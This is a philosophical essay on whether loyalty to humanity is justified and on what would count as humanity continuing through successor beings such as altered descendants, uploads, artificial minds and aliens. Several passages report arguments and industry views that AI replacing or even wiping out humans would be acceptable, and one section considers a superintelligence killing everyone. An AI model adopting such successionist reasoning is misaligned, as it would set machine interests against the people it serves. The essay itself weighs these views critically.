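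Williams expected humans to divide into *collaborators*, who would accept the plan on principle, and *resisters*, who would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compared the resisters to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to their own people. That loyalty is an ethical idea, though "Basque" is not, and the resisters would appeal in the same way to loyalty to their species. He thought we already have the idea of loyalty to our species and rely on it whenever we help people just because they are human. We seldom put it into words because no other creature we know could appeal to its own species in reply.

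The collaborators would rely on principles that any reasonable being could accept, including the aliens. Williams pointed out that such principles might not settle how two very different peoples should live together, and that the two might manage no more than a non-aggression pact. But he also thought the principles could lead further than the collaborators expected, because the aliens might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better off without us. A collaborator who hesitated at that point could not be sure the hesitation wasn't one more prejudice, and Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

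Singer replied, in a passage Grau quotes, that he would be "on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find it necessary to remove our species, but said that if removing us really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu held that self-interest could justify resistance, even against morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams had asked whether an impartial *morality* could justify it.

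The resisters have a better argument than either side gives them, and it doesn't depend on species. Suppose benevolent humans planned to remove the cultural peculiarities of a less orderly alien people without asking them. Most of us would object to that as well. People of any kind have a claim not to be killed or have their minds altered to make the universe more orderly. Someone who believes in impartial rights can explain why, though a utilitarian may have trouble doing so.

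To find out what loyalty adds, we have to remove the coercion, so that the aliens only offer the treatment, explain it honestly and leave alone anyone who refuses. Over a century, nearly everyone accepts. A resister who still mourns what is disappearing can't say that the aliens have wronged anybody, but she can say that she loved human life as it was, with its peculiarities, and try to persuade her neighbours to keep it.

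Williams warned of the coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and violence that often accompany movements based on group identity. He also conceded that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals. He noticed that people tend to approve of group loyalty in the weak and disapprove of it in the powerful. In his story humans are the weaker party, so the resisters sound like a small nation defending its language. "Defend humanity" would sound quite different on a factory farm, where humans are much the stronger party.

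### Setiya's humanism

In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya argues that our reasons to care about human beings go beyond any we have to care about other animals, and that humans hold rights against us that animals do not. This is a stronger claim than that humans happen to matter to us. These rights extend to people born with severe cognitive disabilities. This is the most attractive part of the view, because nobody has to pass a test of mental ability to count as an equal, whereas on Singer's view some people would fail such a test.

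Setiya compares humans with other animals, which doesn't by itself settle the moral status of another rational species. One could extend his view by saying that either being human or being rational is enough to give someone full rights. An intelligent alien would then have the same rights as Ana, and the view would not imply that she should put humans first.

One could instead say that humans have a special reason to care about humans because they are our own kind. Aliens would then have the same reason to care about other aliens, and we could not fairly blame them for acting on it. It would be much harder to defend the claim that everyone, including aliens, has a special reason to care about humans but nobody has one to care about aliens. That claim could only be justified if humans had absolute importance.

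### Whether a shared species is too thin a tie

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that some relationships, such as a parent's to her child, give people special reasons. But nobody thinks we owe each other anything because we all belong to the animal kingdom, and most of us think shared race is a bad basis for loyalty. McMahan asks which of these relationships species membership most resembles. It isn't close or personal, and it doesn't consist in shared values, since some human beings are too severely impaired to share any. That leaves ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, which makes species membership look a lot like race.

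He adds that even if sharing a species did give us special reasons to favor other humans, only humans would have those reasons. Martians would have no reason to treat a severely impaired human better than an animal with similar abilities, except consideration for the humans who cared about that person, much as they might be careful with our pets.

McMahan grants that loyalty to our own species may make people kinder to the most vulnerable humans, but he thinks far more animals suffer because of it than humans benefit. In *The ethics of killing*, he compares this loyalty to nationalism, which can lead citizens to do even more for one another than impartial morality requires while making them less sensitive to outsiders.

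Defenders of humanism mostly reply that he has picked the wrong idea of a human being. Grau says the idea we actually use is much older than genetics and includes a great deal about how people live and respond to one another. Savulescu imagined that we discovered half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. He thought we would hardly mind, and took this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks it shows only that *biological* species doesn't matter to us, because we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, also argues that species membership could matter in more plausible ways than McMahan allows.

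McMahan had considered several versions of this reply. If a shared way of life binds us, then a guide dog takes part in it more fully than some human beings can. And if people's claims on us grow with how much of our life they share, we would owe less to a sick hunter-gatherer whose language and customs are strange to us than to a neighbour with a milder illness. To avoid that ugly result, one would have to say that a shared life gives us extra reasons but that everyone's basic claims are equal.

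This seems the best form of the view, and it applies better to the wish for humanity's survival than to the treatment of animals. A person who hopes that humanity will continue may be loyal to something people have made together over thousands of years, including their languages, jokes, recipes and quarrels. That tie is no longer thin, but it is also no longer a tie to *Homo sapiens* as such, because the silicon neighbours share in what people have made, and a colony of humans who had grown up knowing nothing of it would hardly share in it at all.

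It also helps with the worry about race. Nearly everyone who condemns racial loyalty has no objection to Basques wanting their language to survive. People can love the language without despising anyone, and outsiders can learn it. Loyalty to "the white race" is based on little except ancestry and a record of lies about other people. Loyalty to humanity can be of either kind. Someone who loves human music and storytelling is more like the Basques, but someone who only wants human genes to continue, and thinks this entitles humans to more than others, has no good answer to the comparison with racism.

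### Values that belong to a species

Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), suggests another way that preferring human life might be reasonable. He opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible, partly because he thinks some values are properly relative to a species. Members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. For example, you might treasure walking home with an old friend when you are both tired, while the walk might be worth nothing to a being that never got tired and could be home in a second, and neither of you need be mistaken.

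Agar's argument requires only that some goods depend on having a body and a lifespan roughly like ours, as the pleasures of growing up and growing old together probably do. He doesn't need every human to value the same things. His argument therefore leaves room for the objection one might raise that values don't follow the boundaries between species, since a monk and a professional gambler have hardly any pleasures in common, while an alien might love the cello as much as a human does.

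A more serious objection is that goods of this kind may give us a reason not to *become* another sort of being, but no reason to think the world would be worse if such beings lived in it instead of us, since they would have goods of their own. A defender of Agar can accept this, because a partial reason to prefer our own survival doesn't require that the world would be worse without us. If we have reason to value the tired walk home, we have reason to hope that there will be people to take it, even though a neutral judge wouldn't care whether the universe contained our pleasures or theirs. Anyone who reasons this way must also let every other species reason the same way about itself, whereas a racist would not allow other races to do so.

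### The limit on loyalty

Most people who think we have special reasons to favour our own family or country also think those reasons have limits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's piano lessons, even though strangers need the money more. But he may not steal the money from another child, or favour his daughter when judging a competition. Loyalty can justify favouring someone with what is ours to give, but not wronging anyone else. Ingrid went far beyond this limit when she poisoned a planet to make room for a human colony.

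The same limit should apply to loyalty towards a species. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) discusses giving human rights temporary priority but denies that a theory based on species membership has to put humans first. Singer rejects the limit. According to The New York Review of Books, he sees no moral difference in itself between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. On his view, the father who pays for piano lessons while other children starve is not justified just because he has caused no harm. Anyone who rejects this distinction must therefore either give up most ordinary loyalty too or allow people to kill out of loyalty.

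Suppose Dora, a human pilot, receives distress calls from two space stations that are running out of air. One holds the last 400 humans apart from herself, none of whom she has met. The other holds the last 10,000 members of a non-human people whose lives are as rich as ours. Either group would recover its numbers if rescued, but she can reach only one station in time. She owns the ship, and neither group has a special claim on it.

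Singer would tell Dora to save the 10,000. Someone who believes in loyalty must still decide how much it counts. If there were 400 humans on one station and 410 non-humans on the other, it would seem harsh to blame Dora for saving the humans. But the non-humans outnumber the humans twenty-five to one, and it would be surprising if a tie to strangers could outweigh that, however much history she shares with them. Even a mother who saved her own child while twenty-five others drowned would need a good deal of forgiveness. McMahan would probably say that Dora's tie to the 400 counts for little or nothing.

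Dora could reply that she is also trying to save humanity, which will end if she goes to the other station. That would be a real loss, and if humanity has final value, as Frick believes, even a Martian should count it. But the other people will end too if she goes to the humans, and nothing in the story suggests that their music and history are worth less than ours. If they had flourishing colonies elsewhere, she would have a reason to save the humans that did not depend on loyalty. That reason might still not justify leaving 10,000 individuals to suffocate.

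So she should probably save the larger group. She may grieve for humanity for the rest of her life without being a species narcissist, but she would begin to look like one if she would have chosen the humans no matter how much larger the other group was.

Other versions of the story are easier to judge because they involve wronging someone. Dora may not take the air tanks from the 10,000 to keep the 400 alive, and that would be true even if the non-humans were outnumbered. She also may not divert a ship that both peoples paid for under an agreement to rescue as many as possible. If a non-human pilot with her own ship saved 400 of her people instead of 410 of ours, we could be heartbroken, but we would have no more right to complain than her people would have had about Dora.

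## When successor beings count as a continuation of humanity

The people on Dora's other space station had no connection with us. Successor beings are harder to judge if they descend from humans, began as copies of human minds or grew up on human books, because someone who hoped humanity would survive may feel that it has. Whether she is right depends on what she wanted to continue.

### Five tests of continuity

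Ana could apply at least five tests to the beings that take our place:

- *Biological descent.* An unbroken line of births connects them to us.
- *Cultural inheritance.* They learned languages, stories, music and science from us and are carrying them on.
- *Shared values.* They care about roughly the things we care about.
- *Mental likeness.* They think and feel roughly as we do.
- *Moral worth alone.* Their lives matter as much as ours, wherever they came from and whatever they are like.

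Four hypothetical kinds of successor are altered descendants, copied minds, artificial minds and aliens. The altered descendants live for 400 years and could not have children with anyone alive today, but their ancestors were human, and each generation has taught the next. The copied minds began as detailed scans of dying people's brains and now run on computers. The artificial minds never had brains, and engineers formed them from human books, letters and recordings. The aliens have rich and happy lives, settle on Earth long after the last human has died, and know nothing about us.

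| Test | Altered descendants | Copied minds | Artificial minds | Aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cultural inheritance | Pass | Pass | Pass, if they carry it on and don't just store it | Fail |
| Shared values | Probably pass | Pass at first | Depends how they turn out | Pass only by coincidence |
| Mental likeness | Depends on the alterations | Pass, if they have experiences | Unclear | Unclear |
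| Moral worth alone | Pass | Pass, if they have experiences | Pass, if they have experiences | Pass |

Biological descent is a poor test by itself. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Galápagos*, our descendants a million years from now are furry, small-brained creatures that swim after fish. A test based only on descent would count them as a continuation of humanity but exclude a copy of a woman that still remembers her grandchildren's birthdays.

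*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) deliberately leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only copied minds remained. Copying is confusing partly because it also raises the question of whether the individual survives. If Ana's mind is copied, she may well doubt that the copy would be her. But even if she dies in the scanner and somebody new wakes up with her memories, humanity might continue, because that person can still speak her language, tell her jokes and argue about politics with the other copies.

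A strict shared-values test would imply that humanity has already ended several times. Aristotle defended slavery, and a medieval bishop would have expected most of us to go to hell. Successors seem to count as a continuation of humanity if their values grew out of ours in ways we could follow, as ours grew out of the bishop's.

Moral worth is the only test the aliens pass, but they don't continue anything human. If Ana would be fully satisfied to learn that they were coming, she wanted good lives rather than human survival. Moral worth still matters, because cultural inheritance alone would count an automatic concert hall that played Bach to empty seats forever. The most defensible test is probably that successors continue humanity if they carry on what people have made and their lives also matter morally.

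### Continuity by degrees

Continuity can be a matter of degree. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes that a rational agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighting each person's from 0 to 1 by how much of the agent's own "pattern" of memories, relationships, traits and values that person carries. Egoists give themselves a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarians give everyone 1. Hendrycks favors a position between the two, for communities as well as individuals.

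In the simplified version of his measure, the carriers of each piece of the pattern share the credit for it. If three people remember a village dance, each gets a third of the credit, and if only one remembers it, she gets all of it. Hendrycks thinks this protects us from replacement. A hundred trillion barely contented machines would carry almost none of our history and would split the credit for whatever they did carry.

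The formula protects us less well against replacement by machines that have learned from us than by minds that share nothing with us. The total credit for each piece of the community's pattern is fixed, so a piece contributes the *average* wellbeing of those who carry it. Suppose every human life is worth 50, so the community scores 50. If artificial minds with lives worth 100 then replace everyone and carry on 60% of the pattern, the new score is 60. The formula might therefore rank our replacement as an improvement, even though two fifths of what the community was would be gone.

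Hendrycks presents the formula as a starting point, and he wants artificial minds to join human communities, not supplant them. He compares surplus copies of an artificial mind to copies of *Hamlet*. If someone shredded 999 of the last thousand copies, the play would survive intact. But unlike a book, each copy of a person might mind being destroyed, so the pattern can't be all that matters.

### What Ord's definition lets in

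In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we may give rise to. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill similarly use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological.

Ord had a sensible reason to define "humanity" broadly. If it meant only *Homo sapiens*, our slow evolution into a wiser species would count as a catastrophe. But the definition implies that being *Homo sapiens* has no importance of its own. Altered descendants, copied minds and artificial minds all qualify if they can act for moral reasons. Since the definition counts such successors as human, anyone who accepts it and still objects to some replacement has to object to how it happens or to what the successors are like.

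Ord does require that we give rise to any successors who count as part of humanity, so the aliens are excluded even though they are moral agents too. That requirement makes sense in a book about what we might lose, but it doesn't explain why moral agents who came from us should matter more than those who didn't. To justify that preference, Ana would need one of the partial reasons, such as love of what people have made.

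### Moravec's children and Dietrich's machines

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the debate about evolving machines, and what they would mean for humankind, back at least 150 years. The best-known modern advocate of such machines is the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names him as a source of today's technological utopias. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that machines could soon carry on human culture without human biology. He saw them as our offspring, who would support us for a while and then seek their own fortunes while we faded away like aged parents. He also imagined a robot surgeon that copies a living brain into a computer layer by layer, and he held that a person is the pattern, not the body it runs in.

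Moravec relied on cultural inheritance, and comparing our successors to children makes his future sound natural. Parents hope their children will outlive them, but parents will die anyway, and their children don't usually replace all other children. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses the comparison more modestly. He argues that building such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. Scheffler doubted that a new species would give us the same personal link with the future, but one we had built and taught might come closer. People could build such beings for this reason and still have human children.

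Dietrich argued in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that humanity should let itself go extinct. Humans are wiping out other species, and he thought we also treat one another abominably because we evolved to. He did not expect education to help much. He thought art and science were worth keeping, so he wanted us first to build machines that have "the better angels of our nature" and none of our bad traits.

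Dietrich considered the objection that such machines would be too sensible to feel wonder. They would know from the start that thunder is a shock wave, never having mistaken it for Thor, so they might look after the planet conscientiously but create nothing. He replied that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, would astonish them as much as they astonish us. This reply is appealing, but it may not completely reassure people who don't share a philosopher's fascination with those problems.

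His case against humans is weaker. Even if violence has evolutionary roots, some societies are far more violent than others, so our genes don't determine how violent a society will be. The harm we do to wildlife also doesn't justify replacing us with machines.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for replacement doesn't depend on humans being wicked. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues as follows:

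1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make them without our vices and ailments.
3. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if doing so changes who will exist.
4. Artificial lives could be much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
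5. Therefore, once we can create such lives, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller's proposal rules out suicide and force. People would have fewer children, or none, until humanity died out, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that it is a duty, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children.

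The third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral claim. He defends it by starting from a more widely accepted principle, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves. A policy as large as continuing to burn coal changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one. We therefore can't say that coal made *them* worse off. When we condemn burning it, we seem to be condemning the choice of a worse-off population over a better-off one. If that choice is wrong, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should choose a much better-off population when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

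One could accept the verdict on coal without accepting Shiller's conclusion. Parents owe their children a decent start, but not the best possible childhood. We might likewise owe future generations only the chance to live well, which they could have as ordinary humans but not in a ruined climate. Shiller could reply that human lives look decent only because we have grown numb to ageing and death, a view close to Benatar's. But his conclusion would then depend on that bleak assessment of our lives as well as on the modest-sounding principle.

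The principle also applies only if our loss would be comparatively small. If Scheffler is right, people depend on a human future for much of what they do, so they would lose a lot without one. How much they would lose depends on the successors. Marta would lose little if they took up the cello and loved it, and a great deal if they were blissful and had no interest in music. Shiller's argument is impartial in spirit, but it still needs some test of continuity to determine how much the people who are supposed to step aside would lose.

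Shiller also appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter that our children might be made of silicon. Many couples would disagree, because they want to have and raise a child of their own, and they are not obliged to give that up just because somebody else's child would be happier.

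Shiller answers three objections to replacing humans with artificial creatures. If imperfection makes life richer, we can give the creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including mortality or bad luck in love. To the objection that we could improve humans instead, Shiller replies that this would probably be harder than starting afresh, and that improved humans would still need farmland. And if variety is valuable, we could design creatures that differ from one another far more than people do.

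While discussing variety, he adds that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. This concedes more than he seems to think, because if a few hundred thousand humans would barely reduce the resources available to everyone else, his premises give almost no support to extinction. They support a smaller human population alongside a great many artificial beings, which some people who love humanity could accept. Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving but not multiplying might permit this too.

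### Who welcomes replacement now

Shiller was writing for other philosophers, but some people in the AI industry have reached similar conclusions. David A. Price interviewed several of them for a Wall Street Journal essay in October 2025, including Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, that year. In the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton says he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA". He thinks it would be OK for AI to wipe us out if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that could switch a child off. Most parents wouldn't, but they would want somebody to stop a child who was about to kill the rest of the family.

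The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do are in very influential positions. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The reporter, Sigal Samuel, met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attending doesn't mean that they all agreed with the theme, or that their employers do.

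The people Samuel quotes use different tests of continuity. Dan Faggella, who organised the event, thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and describes it as a flame that humanity happens to be carrying. If machines could carry it further, he sees no reason to tie our moral hopes to 23 chromosomes. His test is moral worth alone, which the aliens could meet as well as any machine. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. He was relying on a very thin form of cultural inheritance, since a parrot can also learn from human speech.

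Others hope to be among the successors themselves. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) The article interprets this as a wish for our species to disappear, but Altman's examples of merging ranged from uploading our brains to becoming close friends with a chatbot, and the second would not make us any less human. In October 2026, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers thought he was welcoming our replacement.

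Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that the fashionable word "successionism" hides this second group, who reject replacement by separate machines but want posthumans to be extensions of ourselves. People who expect to be uploaded want this largely for personal reasons, since they hope to live on. It offers nothing to people who are left out. A biologist at Samuel's symposium expected only a select group to make the transition, and everyone else would find the merger hard to distinguish from a replacement.

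### Successors who kill us first

Torres thinks that killing everyone would be terrible whatever came afterwards. In 2025, Torres gave the example of a superintelligence that destroys humanity within a week and then uses our atoms for its own purposes. Nearly everyone would condemn the suffering and early deaths. Torres leans towards an equivalence view, which holds that nothing else about extinction is bad.

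Inclusive definitions of humanity have an awkward implication when a successor being kills all humans. If the killer is an intelligent being that originated on Earth, Nick Bostrom's definition implies that "humanity" has survived. Ord's definition, taken literally, implies the same if the killer is a moral agent. Neither philosopher would think the murders excusable, but anyone who hears that humanity has a good chance of surviving the century may want to ask whether "humanity" here means human beings.

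No amount of later happiness can make up for the wrong done to the people who were murdered. Courts don't let a murderer inherit from his victim, however wisely he would spend the money. The successors' descendants might still be innocent and have lives well worth living, so we can condemn the killing without wishing those descendants had never existed. The flourishing of machines couldn't justify poisoning us, just as the flourishing of forty colonists couldn't justify what Ingrid did.

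This objection does not apply to Shiller's proposal, because he would have people die out peacefully. Torres also considers a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children. Equivalence views would allow that if the arguments were good and people chose freely. The objection also does not apply if humans survive under the rule of a benevolent AI, which some AI builders think likely, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). Anyone who dislikes that outcome, or a peaceful replacement, needs a different reason for opposing it.

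### Better according to whom

Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to us. One of two possible readings is that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody. Shiller could agree, since he claims that artificial lives would be better for the creatures who live them, and a creature in love can tell that it is happy without an outside judge.

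Alternatively, it may mean that one species can be "better" than another only if someone ranks them. This is more of a problem for Sutton's talk of the best universe and for Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, whom Samuel quotes on having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Such a drive wouldn't show that we should assist it, since the universe also drifts towards cold and darkness and nobody feels obliged to assist that.

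The philosopher Nick Land, who inspired an older and darker accelerationism, welcomes a superintelligence that would wipe us out. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes Vincent Lê, who describes the philosophy as a critique of "human narcissism" and our persistent belief that the universe revolves around us. The universe doesn't revolve around us, as Bernard Williams argued. But if it has no centre of importance, superintelligence isn't at the centre either. Someone who thinks human extinction is justified if it leads to a more intelligent cosmos still believes in absolute importance, but attributes it to a machine instead of to us.

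### Successors who may feel nothing

Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious. He warns that if people reject replacing humanity with machines only on this ground, their position is precarious, because science might some day settle the matter against them. That is true, but it is not a reason to replace humanity before science has settled the matter.

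Suppose a human future would be worth 50, and an artificial one 90 if the machines have experiences and nothing if they don't. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if the chance that they have experiences is above about 56%. If the artificial future could be worth 500, any chance above 10% would be enough, which should make us wary of deciding by arithmetic alone. A better reason for caution is that we can wait. If humans put off replacing themselves for a century, they can still do it afterwards, but if they do it now and the machines turn out to have no experiences, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

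The doubt is stronger for some successors than for others. The altered descendants have living brains much like ours. A faithful copy of a brain at least reproduces the structure that seems to produce our experiences, though people dispute whether that is enough. Artificial minds formed from human culture are the hardest to assess because they pass the cultural test so well. People have written so much about grief and joy that a machine that learned from their writing would describe these feelings well whether or not it felt anything. If the aliens told us about an inner life before they had heard of ours, we would have better evidence that they had one.

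### Heirs of last resort

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, in *Human extinction and AI* (2024), think that humans have intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if a disaster such as an incurable virus were going to end humanity anyway, they think it would be good to have chosen artificial heirs. Torres objects to designing heirs this way and borrows the phrase "digital eugenics" for it.

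The last-resort case separates two questions that Shiller treats as one. A childless woman may be glad to leave her house to a former pupil without thinking that she should have stayed childless so that he could have it. Similarly, Ana could dread the virus, do everything possible to stop it and still be pleased that somebody will look after the libraries, since the artificial heirs would take nothing from her that she wasn't already losing.

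Whether she has any reason to be pleased depends on what the heirs are like. If they can enjoy what they inherit, their existence is good for them and continues something she loves. If they feel nothing, she is like Handfield's imagined donor to the Uffizi, whose paintings would outlast everyone who could look at them. Designing the heirs also carries a responsibility that leaving a house does not, because the designer decides what they will want and what they will be able to suffer, and Viktor would be a bad choice for that role.

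### Refusals that rest on a name

People who reject successor beings usually have reasons, even if they express them badly. They may say that the successors would kill us to make room, might feel nothing, or would be miserable. These reasons apply to anyone, and evidence could remove each of them. They may also say that the successors would let human languages die, or that beings who never tire would not value a tired walk home with a friend. These reasons come from attachment to particular things, so they don't justify wronging anyone.

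Someone might accept that humanity's successors came about peacefully, live good lives, and have kept human songs and habits, yet still object that they aren't human. To find out what she means, we could ask her to consider two groups of altered descendants who are alike in every respect, except that one calls itself human and the other has chosen a new name. If she mourns humanity only when she considers the second group, her objection is to the name.

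If she mourns in front of both, she may be attached to the species itself, like the woman who loved her village. But if she demanded that the successors make way for a few "real" humans, she would owe them a reason other than species membership.

The name "humanity" can also make people too willing to accept a successor. The researcher who was content for the human spirit to live on in machines did not tell Samuel whether the machines would be happy, or whether they would care about anything people had cared about. Viktor might be delighted with machines that felt nothing but carried statues of us between stars. Someone who would accept any successor that called itself humanity is as attached to humanity's image as someone who would refuse any other kind.

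## How the reasons weaken as the replacement lies further ahead

Someone who would hate to see successor beings replace humanity next year may feel much calmer about a replacement in the year 7000. We can test whether this difference is justified by changing only the date.

Suppose the replacement goes as well as it could. After a certain date, people have no more children. Nobody forces or tricks them into this, though some give up things they badly wanted. Everyone already alive lives out a normal life in good company. The successors live as well as humans would have lived, and they carry on most of our languages, music and science. The date could be ten, a hundred, five thousand or a million years from now.

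### Four dates

If the replacement is ten years away, Ana's twelve-year-old granddaughter will probably never be a mother, and a doctor who has spent her career on a cure for childhood leukaemia will soon have no children to treat. Scheffler's and Lenman's arguments about projects that need later people apply almost fully here. They don't apply completely because the successors can carry on some projects. They can read this year's novels, for example, though they won't need a cure for leukaemia.

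If the replacement is a hundred years away, the granddaughter can have children and grandchildren. If the doctor finds her cure in thirty years, it will help patients for another seventy years or more. Hardly anyone alive today will live to see the replacement. People can still object because some work takes longer than a century, or for the sake of the last children in their own families, whom they can almost imagine.

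Five thousand years is about two hundred generations, and roughly the time since people invented writing. Nobody alive today can name or describe a patient, a pupil or a relative who will live that far ahead. An objection to humanity being replaced then has to rest on something that outlasts families and careers, such as the value of humanity or loyalty to it.

A million years is about forty thousand generations, and more than three times the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. By then, the people whom the successors replace may have changed so much that we would hesitate to call them human. Anyone who objects to a replacement that far ahead has to say what she expects will still be there to replace.

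### What we gain from later generations

Handfield has a simple model of why the end of humanity would be bad for the people near it. He divides the world's population into generations that don't overlap, and writes the wellbeing of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, as

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

The first term, p_i, stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys by itself, such as good meals and days without pain. The second, s_i(n), stands for shared goods, which it gets when later generations take part in its projects. Handfield thinks our lives go better, for example, if we set up fair courts and our descendants keep them fair. Only shared goods depend on how many generations follow and on what they do.

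He thinks that shared goods shrink with distance, but he does not say how quickly. He remarks that if everyone gave up philosophy shortly after his death, that would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's, which have already had more than two thousand years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next generation adds 10 units to our wellbeing and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The second adds 5, the third 2.5, and the tenth only about 0.02. However many generations follow, the total never passes 20. If a generation takes twenty-five years, we can work out how much of that total the replacement would cost *us* at each date:

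| Replacement in | New human generations before it | Our loss if the successors carry on nothing | Our loss if they carry on four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 years | 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 years | 200 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 years | 40,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Most of the loss has gone within a century, and the last two dates are indistinguishable.

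The halving is an invented example, and not every project follows this pattern. If someone plants an oak wood, the first generation after her adds little to her project and the fifth adds a good deal. If every later generation, however remote, added the same amount, the loss would never fade. Handfield, however, assumes that projects need people to pursue them for a substantial but finite time after our deaths.

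The last column depends on whether successors can supply shared goods, and Handfield thinks they could in principle. In his view, later achievements must continue ours, but our biological species need not produce them. If unrelated, distant aliens happened to write the symphonies we had hoped our descendants would write, it would do nothing for us. He suggests that a fuller model could weight each later generation by how closely it is connected with ours. He concludes that cultural extinction should worry us more than biological extinction, although for simplicity he treats them as the same event, because he supposes that no other species will inherit our culture.

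All of this concerns the loss to people alive now. The people of the year 7000 will have their own unfinished work, and if the successors drop it, their loss will be as great as ours would be today. There will still be a reason against replacement then, but it will belong to somebody else. Ana can still care on their behalf, as she might care about foreigners whose town is closing down. Handfield grants this when he says that any minimally kind observer would want people's projects to flourish.

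### When a last generation should accept being last

In Handfield's model, someone always gains if humanity goes on a little longer. One more generation benefits the people who would otherwise have been last. The new last generation can't complain that they would have been better off if humanity had ended sooner, because they would not have existed. They will in turn have the same reason to put off the end.

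This becomes sinister when conditions get bad. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 60, and a further generation would add 10 in shared goods, but the new people would live in such heat and hunger that their own lives would be worth −50. Having them raises the present generation's wellbeing from 60 to 70 but creates people who would have been better off never existing. The present generation therefore has partial reasons to continue the species, even though impartial reasons favour stopping. Handfield adds that if creating such people harms them, it may be wrong to do so for our own benefit, in which case extinction would be compulsory.

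The opposite conflict is also possible. The next generation might live well but burn our paintings and abolish our laws. We might then prefer that it never existed, even though its existence would make the world better. Handfield thinks this is less likely, because people whose ways we hated that much would hardly be our cultural descendants, and our culture would already have ended.

Handfield thinks the first conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because at some point all the lives still to come will be wretched. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swallows it in about five billion years, and eventually no star will be able to support life. A few terrible centuries would not be enough to create the conflict, because good ones might follow. He expects people to be slow to recognize when only wretched lives remain, because they will have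 so much to lose by stopping.

Even a million years is early on this timetable, so the physics gives us no reason to welcome a replacement at any of the four dates. Successors might, however, spare the last humans the conflict in Handfield's tragedy, which arises only if nobody else can inherit. If the successors could live happily in conditions that would torment people, and took over people's work, the last humans could stop having children and still have someone to continue that work.

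### The arithmetic of descent

Some people care less about projects than about their biological descendants. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, so on average a grandchild has a quarter of Ana's DNA and a great-grandchild has an eighth. A descendant ten generations on, connected to her by a single line, has on average 1/1,024. After thirty-three generations, the average is less than one of the six billion or so letters of DNA in each of her cells. Because DNA is passed on in long pieces, most descendants at that distance will have none of hers, and a few will have much more than the average.

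In a real population, though, lines of descent soon meet again. As Hawks explains in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live*, you have two parents, four grandparents and, ten generations back, 1,024 lines of ancestry. Thirty generations back you have more than a billion, more than the number of people alive at the time, so many of those lines must lead to the same people. The statistician Joseph Chang proved in 1999 that, if people chose their partners at random, a population of a million would have a common ancestor only about twenty generations back.

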